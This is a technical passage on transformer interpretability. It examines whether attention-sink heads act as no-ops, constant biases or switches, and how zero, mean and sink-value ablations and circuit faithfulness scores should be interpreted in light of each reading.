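The next step is to compare the queries with the highest sink weights, where a switching head would be dormant, with those that have the lowest, where it would be active. Sorting queries by output length instead would exclude the bias reading by definition, because a head that writes a sizeable constant would never count as dormant. The interventions are:

1. Set the head's output to zero.
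2. Replace the output with its mean over many texts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into a mean and a variation around it. Zeroing removes both, and the mean replacement removes only the variation.
3. Leave the attention weights alone and replace the sink value, once with zero and once with its mean over texts. This changes the output by a·(v_new − v_s), where v_new is the replacement.
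4. Block attention to the sink and let the other weights rise until they add up to 1. The output becomes u, so it changes by a·(u − v_s).

Blocking can also be partial. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) adds log η to the sink's logit, which multiplies the sink's weight by η before the weights are rescaled. If the sink's weight starts at a = 0.97, η = 0.1 reduces it to 0.76 and η = 0.01 reduces it to 0.24.

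The table shows where the model's predictions should get worse under each reading. "No-op" and "bias" stand for heads that behave that way on every query, so their "active" rows cover the queries with the lowest sink weights. The last column is the looser combination described earlier, in which the head writes a default that the model needs until something in the text matches.

| Intervention | Queries | No-op | Bias | Switch | Switch with a default |
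|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero the head | Dormant | None | Harm | None | Harm |
| | Active | None | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| Replace output with overall mean | Dormant | None | None | Some harm | Some harm |
| | Active | None | None | Harm | Harm |
| Set sink value to zero | Dormant | None | Harm | None | Harm |
| | Active | None | Harm | None | Little |
| Set sink value to its mean | Both | None | None | None | None |
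| Block the sink | Dormant | Harm | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| | Active | Harm | Harm | Little | Little |

Zeroing the sink value on dormant queries distinguishes the no-op reading from the bias reading. Zeroing the whole head tests for switching, because this harms active queries but not dormant ones only if the head is a switch with an empty off state. If replacing the sink value with its mean does harm, the value contains information about the particular text, which is inconsistent with all three readings. Blocking the sink shows whether the head needs a token to absorb its attention, but not whether the sink is a no-op or a bias.

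The results in Fesser and colleagues' single-head task match the switch column. Zeroing the sink value changed the output by 0.008 (root mean square) on queries where the head had to add nothing and by 0.0006 on the others. Blocking the sink changed it by 0.50 and 0.08, respectively. Replacing the sink's value with an ordinary token's value changed it by 0.98 and 0.08, so the small effect of zeroing is not a programming error.

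The tags that Zhang and colleagues propose would produce the same pattern as a switch with a default. To test whether the model needs only a constant or reads a signal from the sink, a researcher can replace a·v_s with its average over all queries and leave (1 − a)·u unchanged. This harms performance if later layers use the difference between queries that attend to the sink and queries that do not, but not if the model needs only a constant.

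Small errors in the code can invalidate all of this. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program that zeroed a head's slice of the attention layer's output after the output matrix had mixed all the heads. In GPT-2 small, the effects measured this way had a correlation of only 0.057 with those from zeroing the head before the matrix, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

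In many recent models, several heads share one set of keys and values, so editing a stored sink value affects all of them unless the researcher first makes a separate copy for the head under test. Editing what heads write at the first position can also change the sink's own vector in later layers. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) leaves that position unmodified and treats it as part of the model's structure.

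### An invented head

In this invented example, a head raises the score of a closing bracket when a bracket is open. The first component of its output is the strength of the bracket signal, and the second comes only from the sink. The sink value is (0, 0.2). On 90% of queries, a is 0.97 and the other tokens' average u is (1, 0). On the remaining 10%, a is 0.05 and u is (2, 0).

| Intervention | Output when dormant | Output when active | Rise in loss when dormant | Rise in loss when active |
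|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.03, 0.19) | (1.90, 0.01) | – | – |
| Zero the head | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Replace output with overall mean | (0.22, 0.18) | (0.22, 0.18) | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| Set sink value to zero | (0.03, 0) | (1.90, 0) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Set sink value to its mean | (0.03, 0.19) | (1.90, 0.01) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Block the sink | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.15 | 0.00 |

The average sink weight is 0.88, so by most criteria this is a sink head. On dormant queries, nearly all of its output comes from the sink, but deleting that part does not raise the loss. Zeroing the whole head raises the loss only on active queries. Blocking attention to the sink raises it only on dormant queries, because the head then writes a strong bracket signal where no bracket is open. The head is therefore a switch that writes nothing useful when it is off. It would be a switch with a default if,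 on dormant queries, zeroing the sink value had raised the loss as much as zeroing the head, and replacing the sink value with its mean had not.

### Means that mix dormant and active queries

In this example, the head never produces the overall mean output, (0.22, 0.18). The mean's bracket signal is about seven times as strong as the dormant signal and about a ninth as strong as the active one. Replacing the output with this mean therefore disturbs the dormant queries, which zeroing does not harm. Averaged over all queries, the loss rises by 0.054 with the mean and by 0.040 with zero, so replacing with the mean looks more harmful, although it is supposed to be the gentler intervention.

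Separate means for dormant and active queries avoid this. Another solution is to replace activations with their most common value, as *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) does after observing that they often have a prominent peak. The invented head's most common output is the dormant one, so this replacement shows what would have happened if the head had stayed off. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* takes a separate mean at each token position, but that mean still mixes dormant and active outputs if the head is dormant at position 50 of one text and active at position 50 of another.

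Zero can also be an unusual value. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zero and the dataset mean as different doses of one intervention, and marks the range in which a dose remains typical of the model. A replacement outside that range may do damage simply because later layers never received such a value in training.

Comparing the two replacements is still informative. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the five heads in Llama 3.1 8B that matter most for GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Zeroing these heads lowered the score by about 41%, and replacing their outputs with their means lowered it by about 36%. So most of the damage comes from losing what varies with the input. The bias reading does not predict this for these heads.

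Mean replacement alone can mislead in the other direction, because it preserves any constant the heads add. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) replaced the outputs of all first-layer heads with their means, which raised the model's error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, and concluded that these heads are comparatively less useful. Only zeroing the outputs could show whether the model needs a constant from them.

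### How many heads can a model do without?

Running the full procedure on every head of a large model is expensive, so it helps to know which simple measurement best predicts that a head is inactive. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared 12 scores on 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Six of the scores are basic measurements:

- the average attention weight on the first token
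- the average entropy of the attention weights, which is low when attention concentrates on a few tokens
- the length of the first token's value vector
- the average length of all value vectors
- the length of the head's output at the last token
- the average length of the head's output over all tokens

The other six divide each of these by its average over the heads in the same layer.

For each input, the researchers computed a score for each head during the forward pass, zeroed the heads that the score marked as inactive, and let the model answer. They did this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, with five worked examples in each prompt. By varying the score threshold, they removed up to about 30% of heads. The table shows the largest share they could remove while accuracy stayed within 1% of the original.

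| Model | Chosen by first-token attention | Chosen by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.56% | 17.11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.01% | 10.97% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.42% | 8.34% |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 1.46% | 19.54% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.25% | 7.54% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.04% | 9.88% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.61% | 12.18% |

On average, more than 12% of heads were removable, and first-token attention alone missed removable heads amounting to more than 7% of all heads. The average length of a head's output relative to its layer was the best score for 8 of the 14 models and among the top three for 13. First-token attention was best for Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Qwen2.5 14B.

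The comparison somewhat favours the new scores, because the right-hand column shows the best of eleven for each model, chosen on the same test that measures success. But the advantage does not depend on this selection. In three models for which Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report a single output-length score throughout, that score identified 8.60% of heads on average, against 2.64% for first-token attention. Measuring the output after the output matrix instead of before it changed the average only slightly, to 8.29%.

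MMLU was the strictest of the three tests. On average, 21.38% of heads could be removed on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and 14.45% on WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to.

These percentages describe an average input, and the set of selected heads changes from one forward pass to the next, so they do not identify a fixed set of useless heads. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers zeroed all the selected heads at once, which suggests that even the sum of their small outputs mattered little on this test. The experiment provides little evidence about heads that write a large constant, because a score that selects heads with small outputs would not select them.

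### Why attention weight is a poor proxy

Measuring attention to the first token often misses the sink. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B tends to use the second token as its sink and that OLMo 2 7B uses two sinks. A head in either model can therefore be fully dormant while putting little weight on the first token.

Even when the sink token is correctly identified, the attention weight on it doesn't measure what the head writes. A head that attends to many tokens can write little if their value vectors are all short, and a head that attends strongly to a sink can still write a lot if the sink's value vector is not short. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared several scores on Llama 3.1 8B, setting each threshold to select about 10% of the heads. For each score based on values, outputs or entropy, fewer than 19% of the heads it selected were also selected by the score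 based on attention to the first token.

A higher sink weight does not always mean a shorter output either, because of the partial cancellation that *Contribution Weights* describes. For fixed u and v_s, the output is shortest at

a = u·(u − v_s) / ‖u − v_s‖²,

provided this lies between 0 and 1. It is below 1 whenever v_s·(u − v_s) is negative, as it is when the two vectors point in opposing directions.

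Attention thresholds also transfer badly between datasets. To select 15% of the heads in OLMo 2 7B Instruct by first-token attention, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.077 on MMLU, 0.109 on WinoGrande and 0.265 on PIQA. The cutoff of 0.3 that Gu and colleagues use for the sink ratio would select fewer than 15% on all three. The selected heads were mostly in late layers on MMLU, but many were in early layers on PIQA. The thresholds for relative output length varied much less (0.457, 0.473 and 0.435), as did the distribution of selected heads over layers.

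Text length explains part of the instability, because sink weights tend to fall as texts get longer, and five-example MMLU prompts run to about 3,000 tokens. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, found that sink weights fall least in the heads with the strongest sinks. A fair comparison between two kinds of text therefore requires texts of the same length.

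Output length averaged over tokens can also mislead, because a low average can hide large outputs on a few tokens. The invented head writes a vector of length 0.20 on nine queries out of ten and 1.90 on the tenth, which averages 0.37. If the average for its layer were 1.2, its relative score would be 0.31. Every threshold that selected 15% of heads in OLMo 2 would classify this head as inactive, although the model depends on it whenever a bracket is open.

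### What multiple-choice tests miss

A multiple-choice test uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to the answers at the last position, so damage elsewhere in the text counts only if it affects that position. For this reason, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues included the output at the last token among their scores. They did not test longer answers, and they warn that when a model writes text, zeroing one wrongly selected head can ruin everything that follows.

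Removing heads with high sink weights can hurt one benchmark far more than another. Sok and colleagues zeroed single heads in three models and found that zeroing those with high average sink weights hardly changed MMLU accuracy. They then permanently removed the 12.5% of heads with the highest sink weights. In Qwen3 4B, MMLU accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.0%, but accuracy on GSM8K, where the model writes out a solution, fell from 86.1% to 31.7%. Gemma 3 12B lost much less on GSM8K, falling from 71.5% to 66.7%.

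Sok and colleagues ranked the heads by their attention on MMLU questions. Some of the removed heads may be dormant on those questions but active during a calculation, as the switch reading allows. Errors that build up over a long answer could also explain the drop. Zeroing the same heads only on queries where their sink weight is high would help distinguish these explanations.

A drop in score after zeroing a head also needs to be compared with the drop from zeroing random heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* zeroed five random heads in Llama 3.1 8B and saw GSM8K fall by about 6%, with a standard deviation almost as large, while MMLU fell by 0.2%. A loss of a few percent on GSM8K is therefore weak evidence about the role of a particular head.

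Accuracy is a coarse measure even for short answers. GPT-2 small scored 99.5% on Huang's copying task and 0% on simple sums. Accuracy cannot fall below 0%, and near 100% the model can become much less confident without changing an answer. The log-probability of the correct answer can still fall in both cases.

Huang used half of the copying examples to choose five heads and the other half to test them. Zeroing one of these heads lowered this log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. The effect was real but not clearly specific to copying. The gap between the chosen heads and random ones was larger on copying than on sums, but that difference was not statistically significant and shrank in a larger run.

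### Later layers that compensate

Other parts of a model can also compensate for the loss of an active head, so removing it may change the output very little. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they removed one attention layer of a language model, another layer often compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation for single heads. They define a head's direct effect as what its output adds to the correct token's score without passing through later layers. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3.

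Rushing and Nanda found such compensation in many later-layer heads across several model families, although it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. They attribute possibly 30% of it to the final normalisation. Removing a head often shortens the residual stream vector, and normalisation then enlarges the remaining components' output, including their support for the correct token. For one head in Pythia 160M, they checked the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was strongest. Normalisation enlarged the rest on all of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with zero, on 98.75% when they used its mean output, and on 90.66% when they used its output from another text. Zeroing a head can therefore understate its importance more than other replacements do.

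A head's direct effect helps to tell whether it is dormant or compensated. If a head has a large direct effect on a query but removing it leaves the loss unchanged, the head is active and the model has compensated. A small direct effect is less conclusive, because the head may work through later layers.

Testing heads one at a time also overlooks backup heads, which compensate when other heads are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined eight known backups for three main heads in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone placed a backup above another head only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the main heads were removed raised this to 94%. A backup could look like a no-op in every single-head test, so a researcher who suspects one should repeat the interventions with the main heads removed.

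*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that not all of this is repair. It attributes much of the apparent response to heads that already oppose the removed head in the unmodified model, and whose opposition shrinks when that head's output does. Under either explanation, the change in loss can be much smaller than the head's own contribution.

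## What does each reading imply for a claim about what a head does?

The interventions in the previous section can show how an individual head uses the sink, but researchers rarely run all of them when they describe a circuit. They usually look at where each head attends, intervene on its output, and give it a label such as "induction head". Each step supports different conclusions under the three readings.

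### How researchers make and score a circuit claim

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, described one of the best-known circuits. It lets GPT-2 small complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. They call this task indirect object identification and measure performance by the logit difference, the model's output score for the right name minus its score for the repeated one. GPT-2 small averages 3.56.

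Wang and colleagues searched backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced what it sends directly to the output with what it sends when the same sentence has three unrelated names, and recorded the change in the logit difference. This kind of replacement is called patching. They then looked for the heads that influence the heads they had found, and so on. They used attention patterns to help choose the labels. For example, three heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name and copy it to the output, so the researchers call them name movers. The full circuit has 26 heads, each at a particular position in the sentence.

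A circuit is faithful if it can do the task when everything outside it has a replacement output. Zero ablation uses zero as the replacement, and mean ablation uses the average output over a set of inputs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives a common formula:

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)].

Here m(M) is the average score of the full model, m(C) is the score with everything outside the circuit replaced, and m(∅) is the score with everything replaced. A perfect circuit scores 1. Removing only the circuit tests whether it is complete. If it is, the score should be close to m(∅).

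Wang and colleagues used a simpler measure. Mean ablation outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 0.46, so they report that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. The circuit did less well on completeness, which they tested by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. A search found sets of heads whose removal made the two scores differ by up to 3.09.

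### Dropping the sink from the diagram

Under the no-op reading, a researcher can leave the edge from the first token to the head out of the circuit diagram. When a is close to 1 for a query, the whole head is outside the circuit there, although it can belong to the circuit at other positions or on other inputs.

Removing the edge from the running model takes more care, because the researcher has to delete the sink's value without changing the other attention weights. Masking the first token would enlarge those weights, as described earlier, and the resulting damage could make the edge look essential.

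The no-op reading also weakens the common control of zeroing random heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) zeroed all induction heads in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The two smaller models then predicted an artificial sequence at chance level, and the largest did much worse than before. Zeroing the same number of random other heads had little effect. But if many of those heads were dormant on the test sequences, zeroing them would have done nothing. A stricter control would zero other heads whose outputs are as large as those of the induction heads on the same inputs.

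### Zero or mean as the baseline

Under the bias reading, zeroing a head also removes a constant that later components need. Suppose that changing the head's output x raises the loss by the square of the change. Averaged over all queries, the rise is then

- with zero ablation: variance of x + (mean of x)²
- with mean ablation: variance of x.

Zero ablation therefore adds the squared mean, which is the error from losing the constant. This can reverse a ranking, as in the following example with two invented heads. Head A has a sink value of 1 and other values of 0, and its sink weight alternates between 0.95 and 0.85. Head B has a sink value of 0 and other values that average 1.5. Its sink weight is 0.98 on four queries out of five and 0.02 on the fifth.

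| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.95 or 0.85 | 0.03 or 1.47 |
| Mean output | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Rise in loss with zero ablation | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Rise in loss with mean ablation | 0.0025 | 0.33 |

Zero ablation ranks head A first, and mean ablation ranks head B first by a wide margin. Mean ablation is the fairer test of a claim that a head provides information about the text, because head A provides almost none. For a claim that the model can do without the head, zero ablation is the right test. The example assumes that the model needs head A's constant. If later layers ignored it, zeroing head A would do no harm.

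More than a year before Sun and colleagues proposed the bias reading, Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation over zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later components might rely on a head's average output as an implicit bias. They also found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* shows how much the baseline can affect a ranking of heads in GPT-2 small. It ranked heads by the damage from removing each one alone. Zero ablation placed a known backup head above another head 60% of the time, compared with 75% for mean ablation and 69% for substituting the head's output from a random prompt and position. Constants unrelated to the task could explain the poor result with zero ablation, but the experiment did not test this.

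The choice between mean and zero ablation also changes faithfulness scores. Suppose information from the text adds 3.5 to the full model's score, the circuit provides 3 of this, and constants from heads outside the circuit add another 2. With mean ablation, the constants are always present and cancel out of the formula, so faithfulness is 3 / 3.5, or 0.86. With zero ablation, only the full model has them, so faithfulness is 3 / 5.5, or 0.55. If the constants lowered the score by 1, zero ablation would give 3 / 2.5, or 1.2, and the circuit would appear to outperform the model.

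*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a related problem in a three-billion-parameter Llama model. One method selected heads that performed well when all other heads were set to zero, but removing the selected heads did much less damage than removing the circuit. The paper's explanation is that high faithfulness under zero ablation can come from redundancy or from removing heads that interfere.

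*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation but lists three objections to it: the mean can be a value the model never produces, its effect on performance can be unpredictable, and it removes variation that the model may need. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits by replacing activations outside the circuit with those from an altered prompt. With mean ablation instead, the circuits for completing Python documentation scored 0.00 in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B but 0.92 in Llama 3.2 1B. The sink may not be the cause, but a faithfulness score clearly means little unless the reader knows how activations were replaced.

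### Labels that hold only on some inputs

Under the switch reading, a label such as "name mover" describes what a head does when it is active. Even a careful search can miss the head on inputs where it is dormant. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses a search method called EAP-IG, which compares each prompt with an altered version that has a different answer. The method rates each component by multiplying the change in its output by the gradient of the model's score. A head that is dormant on both prompts has almost the same output on both, so its rating is close to zero.

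Guo and colleagues found that head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B is active on code and dormant on Wikipedia. A circuit found on encyclopedia text would probably not include this head, but its absence would not be evidence about its role in code. The search compares two prompts, so it also misses a head that adds the same constant to both, even if the model fails without that constant.

The label that fits a head can depend on the input. Wang and colleagues call head 0.10 in GPT-2 small a fuzzy duplicate token head because it attends from the second "John" to the first. It does not do this on repeated random tokens. On ordinary web text, it mostly attends to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name, it attends to an earlier occurrence. A researcher who tested the head only on random tokens would have rejected a label that fits it on names.

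Li and Subramani measured how much circuits vary, using six tasks and five models. They defined a task's circuit as the components that appear in the circuits of at least half of its examples. With EAP-IG, a median of 88.6% of the components in an example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit. Zeroing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit. They report that their conclusions also hold with mean ablation.

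This is only weak evidence against the idea that different tasks use different heads. The circuits consist largely of feed-forward blocks, which have no sink, so comparing them reveals little about switching in heads. Feed-forward blocks make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits in the two Gemma 2 models. The circuits found also depend heavily on the search method. On a scale where 1 means identical, the circuits that two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A head can therefore be missing from a published circuit because the researchers used another method.

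A difference between two circuits is also weak evidence that heads switch. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether circuits found on one band of inputs work better on that band than circuits found elsewhere. They worked better when the replacement activations came from other inputs, with p-values of at most 0.028 in every model. With mean ablation the advantage was not significant in any model, and with zero ablation it disappeared or reversed. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the replacement activations, not from real specialisation. The mean-ablation result is harder to interpret in the larger models, where the components common to all the circuits had almost no accuracy on their own.

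If a head switches between active and dormant states, its mean output over a mixed dataset matches neither state, as the invented bracket head showed. Its mean output over inputs where it is dormant is a better baseline. For head B in the table above, replacing the output with this dormant mean leaves dormant queries unchanged and raises the average loss by 0.41, close to the result of replacing it with zero.

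*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) comes close to this design. The model sees sums whose answers are all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and has to continue the pattern. The researchers removed the heads that add the extra one in three ways: with zeros, with means over 100 ordinary sums, and with a separate replacement for each example. Every method lowered accuracy on the altered sums to 0% and made the model give the ordinary answer 100% of the time. The methods would be expected to agree if these heads write little on ordinary sums, but they could still differ in ways that scores of 0% and 100% don't show.

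### How three published circuits treat the first token

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by whether they find and promote the right next token on a random sequence that then repeats. The head has nothing to match until the sequence repeats, so the test deliberately activates it and does not show what it does on other text. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 in GPT-2 small pass this kind of test, but in Wang and colleagues' circuit, later heads use the output of these two heads to locate the first mention of the repeated name, not to copy the next word.

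Olsson and colleagues left the start marker out of their copying test by mistake. They note that without it, some heads that match patterns in real text score far too low on the test's random sequences. Losing the usual sink might explain this. Barbero and colleagues' small models, which always had a marker in training, also did much worse without one.

Olsson and colleagues tested whether induction heads cause in-context learning (the improvement in predictions as the text gets longer) by zeroing single heads in small models. They first recorded every head's attention pattern in an unmodified run and then kept those patterns fixed, so zeroing one head could not change the sink weights of later heads. But this method misses a head whose only effect is to turn another head on or off.

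Under the bias reading, zeroing a head should exaggerate its importance, but the measure Olsson and colleagues used partly corrects for this. It is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, so a constant that matters equally at both positions cancels out. The claim that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in small models is therefore fairly safe under all three readings. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlational evidence.

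In their work on indirect object identification, Wang and colleagues replaced a head's whole output at a position, including whatever came from the sink at the first token, with a mean. They calculated a separate mean for each sentence template, using sentences with the same structure but three different names.

This choice of baseline works well under the switch reading for some heads. Duplicate token heads respond to a repeated name, and the reference sentences have none. These heads should be dormant at the position where the repeated name would be, so their mean should be close to their dormant output, and the baseline turns them off. Name movers still have names to copy in the reference sentences, so their mean is a blend of active outputs, and the baseline scrambles what they write without turning them off.

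The 87% score is consistent with both the no-op reading and the bias reading, because mean ablation preserves any constant that the sink adds. The result shows only that 26 heads can do most of the task if all other heads still supply their average outputs. The noise under zero ablation suggests that some of those averages matter, but Wang and colleagues give no figures for that noise.

They mention attention to the start token for one head, 5.8, which they call a fuzzy induction head. This head attends most to the start token and second most to the token that gives it its label, with a weight below 0.1 on the latter. Removing the head from a version of the circuit still lowered the logit difference from 4.07 to 3.83. A researcher who excluded every head that attends mainly to the first token would have missed this head.

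The circuit's description also depends on its inputs. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the right name, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% on the original sentences. Heads that normally attend to the repeated subject also attended to the second mention of the right name, which the original sentences never contain.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had labelled it a negative name mover because it lowers the score of the right name. McDougall and colleagues found that it does something more general on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its score.

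They tested this description by deleting everything else the head does. At each position, they kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted would come next, and only the part that lowers those tokens' own scores. They replaced the rest with means. They then calculated

effect explained = 1 − D_test / D_mean,

where D_test measures how far this changes the model's predictions, and D_mean how far they change when the head's whole direct contribution is at its mean. The result was 76.9%.

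The start marker is rarely a likely next word, so the test normally replaces its contribution with a mean, as the baseline does. Any constant from the sink is therefore present in both measurements, and the 76.9% does not measure whether the model needs that constant. The score is also less distinctive than it looks, because the two parts of the test explained more than 50% for many other heads.

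In their detailed analysis of the head's attention, McDougall and colleagues selected the two most attended tokens other than the start marker. On the 5% of predictions where the head helped most, these tokens received an average weight of 0.21 each, leaving more than half of the attention for the marker and the rest of the text. Excluding the marker is harmless if it adds nothing, but they did not test this.

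The label mainly describes the head's active state. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions where the head has the greatest effect, and 80% of the sample fitted the description. They acknowledge that they do not explain when the head activates or how strongly. Their comparison with an overall mean also has the weakness described above.

Removing one head can also change another head's state. Removing the name movers leaves head 10.7 and a similar head with no predicted name to suppress, so these two heads lower the correct name's score less. They account for 39% of the compensation after the removal.

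### Leaving the first token out of a dataset

Many researchers exclude the first token when they average activations or train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions called features. They do this because that token's massive activations are so large. If those activations had the average sizes that Sun and colleagues measured in Llama 2 7B, and every other entry had a typical size of 0.2, the first token would account for about 98% of the total squared length of the activation vectors in a text of 1,000 tokens. An autoencoder trained to minimise squared error would mainly learn to reproduce that one vector.

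Averages have the same problem. The first token would add about 2.6 to the mean in its largest dimension, 13 times the size of a typical entry. Replacing activations at other positions with that mean would give them a value they never normally have. Averages of a head's output are much less sensitive to the first token, because at that position the head writes only the sink's value vector, which usually has a small norm.

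Excluding the first token's own vector does not remove its effect on later tokens. Every later head output still includes a·v_s. What the exclusion risks therefore depends on the reading:

- If the sink is a no-op, the dataset loses little about what heads write. The danger comes when a researcher runs the model with the autoencoder's reconstructions in place of the original vectors. The autoencoder has never seen a massive activation and will probably reproduce it badly. In a model like Llama 2 7B, the sink could then disappear, and dormant heads would start writing content from the text. Keeping the original vector at the first position avoids this.
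- If the sink adds a constant, an autoencoder trained on head outputs can store it in its own bias term, where no feature represents it. A list of features would then omit something the model needs. Deleting features would leave the constant in place, so the experiment would resemble mean ablation, not zero ablation.
- If the sink is a switch, the features can show what a head writes when it is active but not where its attention goes when it is dormant. A circuit built from them would show the head's effects without showing why it is silent on other inputs.

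A related practice is to drop the first token from an attention map and rescale the remaining weights to add to 1. In the earlier example with a sink logit of 5 and other logits of 0, 1 and 0, the best-matching token receives about 1.8% of the attention. Rescaling raises this to 58%, which makes a dormant head look active.

Excluding only the first position can also miss other sinks, such as the first full stop in Llama 2 7B or the second token in Qwen2.5 7B. In other models it discards real content. Guo and colleagues point out that OLMo 7B has no start marker, so its first token is ordinary text. It is safer to identify sinks in each model by the attention they receive and their vector length, provided the researcher also reports how much of each head's attention went to the excluded tokens.

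## How should a circuit show what turns a head on or off?

If the switch reading holds for a head, part of the model's computation sets that head's sink weight. A circuit diagram that shows only what heads copy between tokens leaves this part out.

### Two paths through a head

A head's four matrices work in pairs. The query and key matrices, known as the query-key path, determine the logits and so where the head attends. The value and output matrices, known as the output-value path, determine what the head adds to the residual stream from each token it attends to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage and colleagues (2021), introduced this division, according to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods.

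In a·v_s + (1 − a)·u, the query-key path sets the sink weight a and the weights r_j inside u, and the output-value path sets the vectors that these weights multiply. The no-op and bias readings are mainly claims about the output-value path, because they concern the size of the sink's contribution and whether the model depends on it. The switch reading is a claim about the query-key path, through which information at the querying position can change a head's output even if the head copies nothing from that position.

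### Neurons that turn heads off in GPT-2

Individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks can act on the sink weight. An active neuron adds a multiple of a fixed output vector w to the residual stream, and later heads compute their queries from the result. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, searched for neurons that use this route in a replication of GPT-2 medium, which has 98,304 neurons and 384 heads. For each neuron and head, they computed the score

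h = w · (W_Qᵀ k_s),

where w has length 1, W_Q is the head's query matrix and k_s is the start marker's key. A positive score means that activating the neuron should raise the sink logit and turn the head down. Gurnee and colleagues call such a neuron an attention deactivation neuron. A negative score suggests the opposite effect.

The search needs only the model's weights and the marker's key, but it leaves out the other tokens. Adding w to the stream also changes their logits, and a neuron that raised every logit by the same amount would leave the attention weights unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also ran an intervention that accounts for the whole softmax. They deleted one neuron's contribution from the input of one head at the current position, left every other path through the model unchanged, and measured the head again. They tested random tokens in the second half of the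 text, because attention to the marker is high near the start for other reasons.

Their main example is neuron 3594 in layer 4, which had the highest score in its layer for head 0 in layer 5. Deleting the neuron's positive activations lowered the head's attention to the marker and increased the norm of the head's output. They plot these changes token by token but give no average. An appendix adds five more neuron-head pairs, including three different neurons in layer 14 that act on the same head in layer 15.

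The length of the marker's vector indicates how much a head can be turned down. In the median head, before attention weighting, this vector is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. If the other tokens' average has length 1, then at a sink weight of 0.97 the marker contributes a vector of length 0.05 and the other tokens contribute 0.03, so the output is at most 0.08 long. At a sink weight near zero, its length is about 1.

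The intervention is good evidence that single neurons can control a head's sink weight. It does not show how often the model relies on such neurons, because Gurnee and colleagues picked neuron-head pairs with extreme scores and measured the head's attention and output norm, not the model's predictions.

### Later evidence on the same mechanism

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) applied the score to a version of OLMo 7B. It scaled both vectors to length 1, which turns the score into a cosine, and set a cutoff of 0.71 for the cosine's absolute value. Only 21 of 352,256 neurons reached the cutoff for any head, and all 21 appeared to turn heads off. The cutoff is very strict, since two random vectors with 4,096 entries typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. Many neurons below it could still affect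 the sink weight, particularly in combination.

Whether a neuron turns a head on or off is less certain in OLMo than in GPT-2. An OLMo neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the same neuron could turn a head on at one token and off at another. Gerstner and Schütze guessed the usual sign from the weights and warn that this guess is not very trustworthy.

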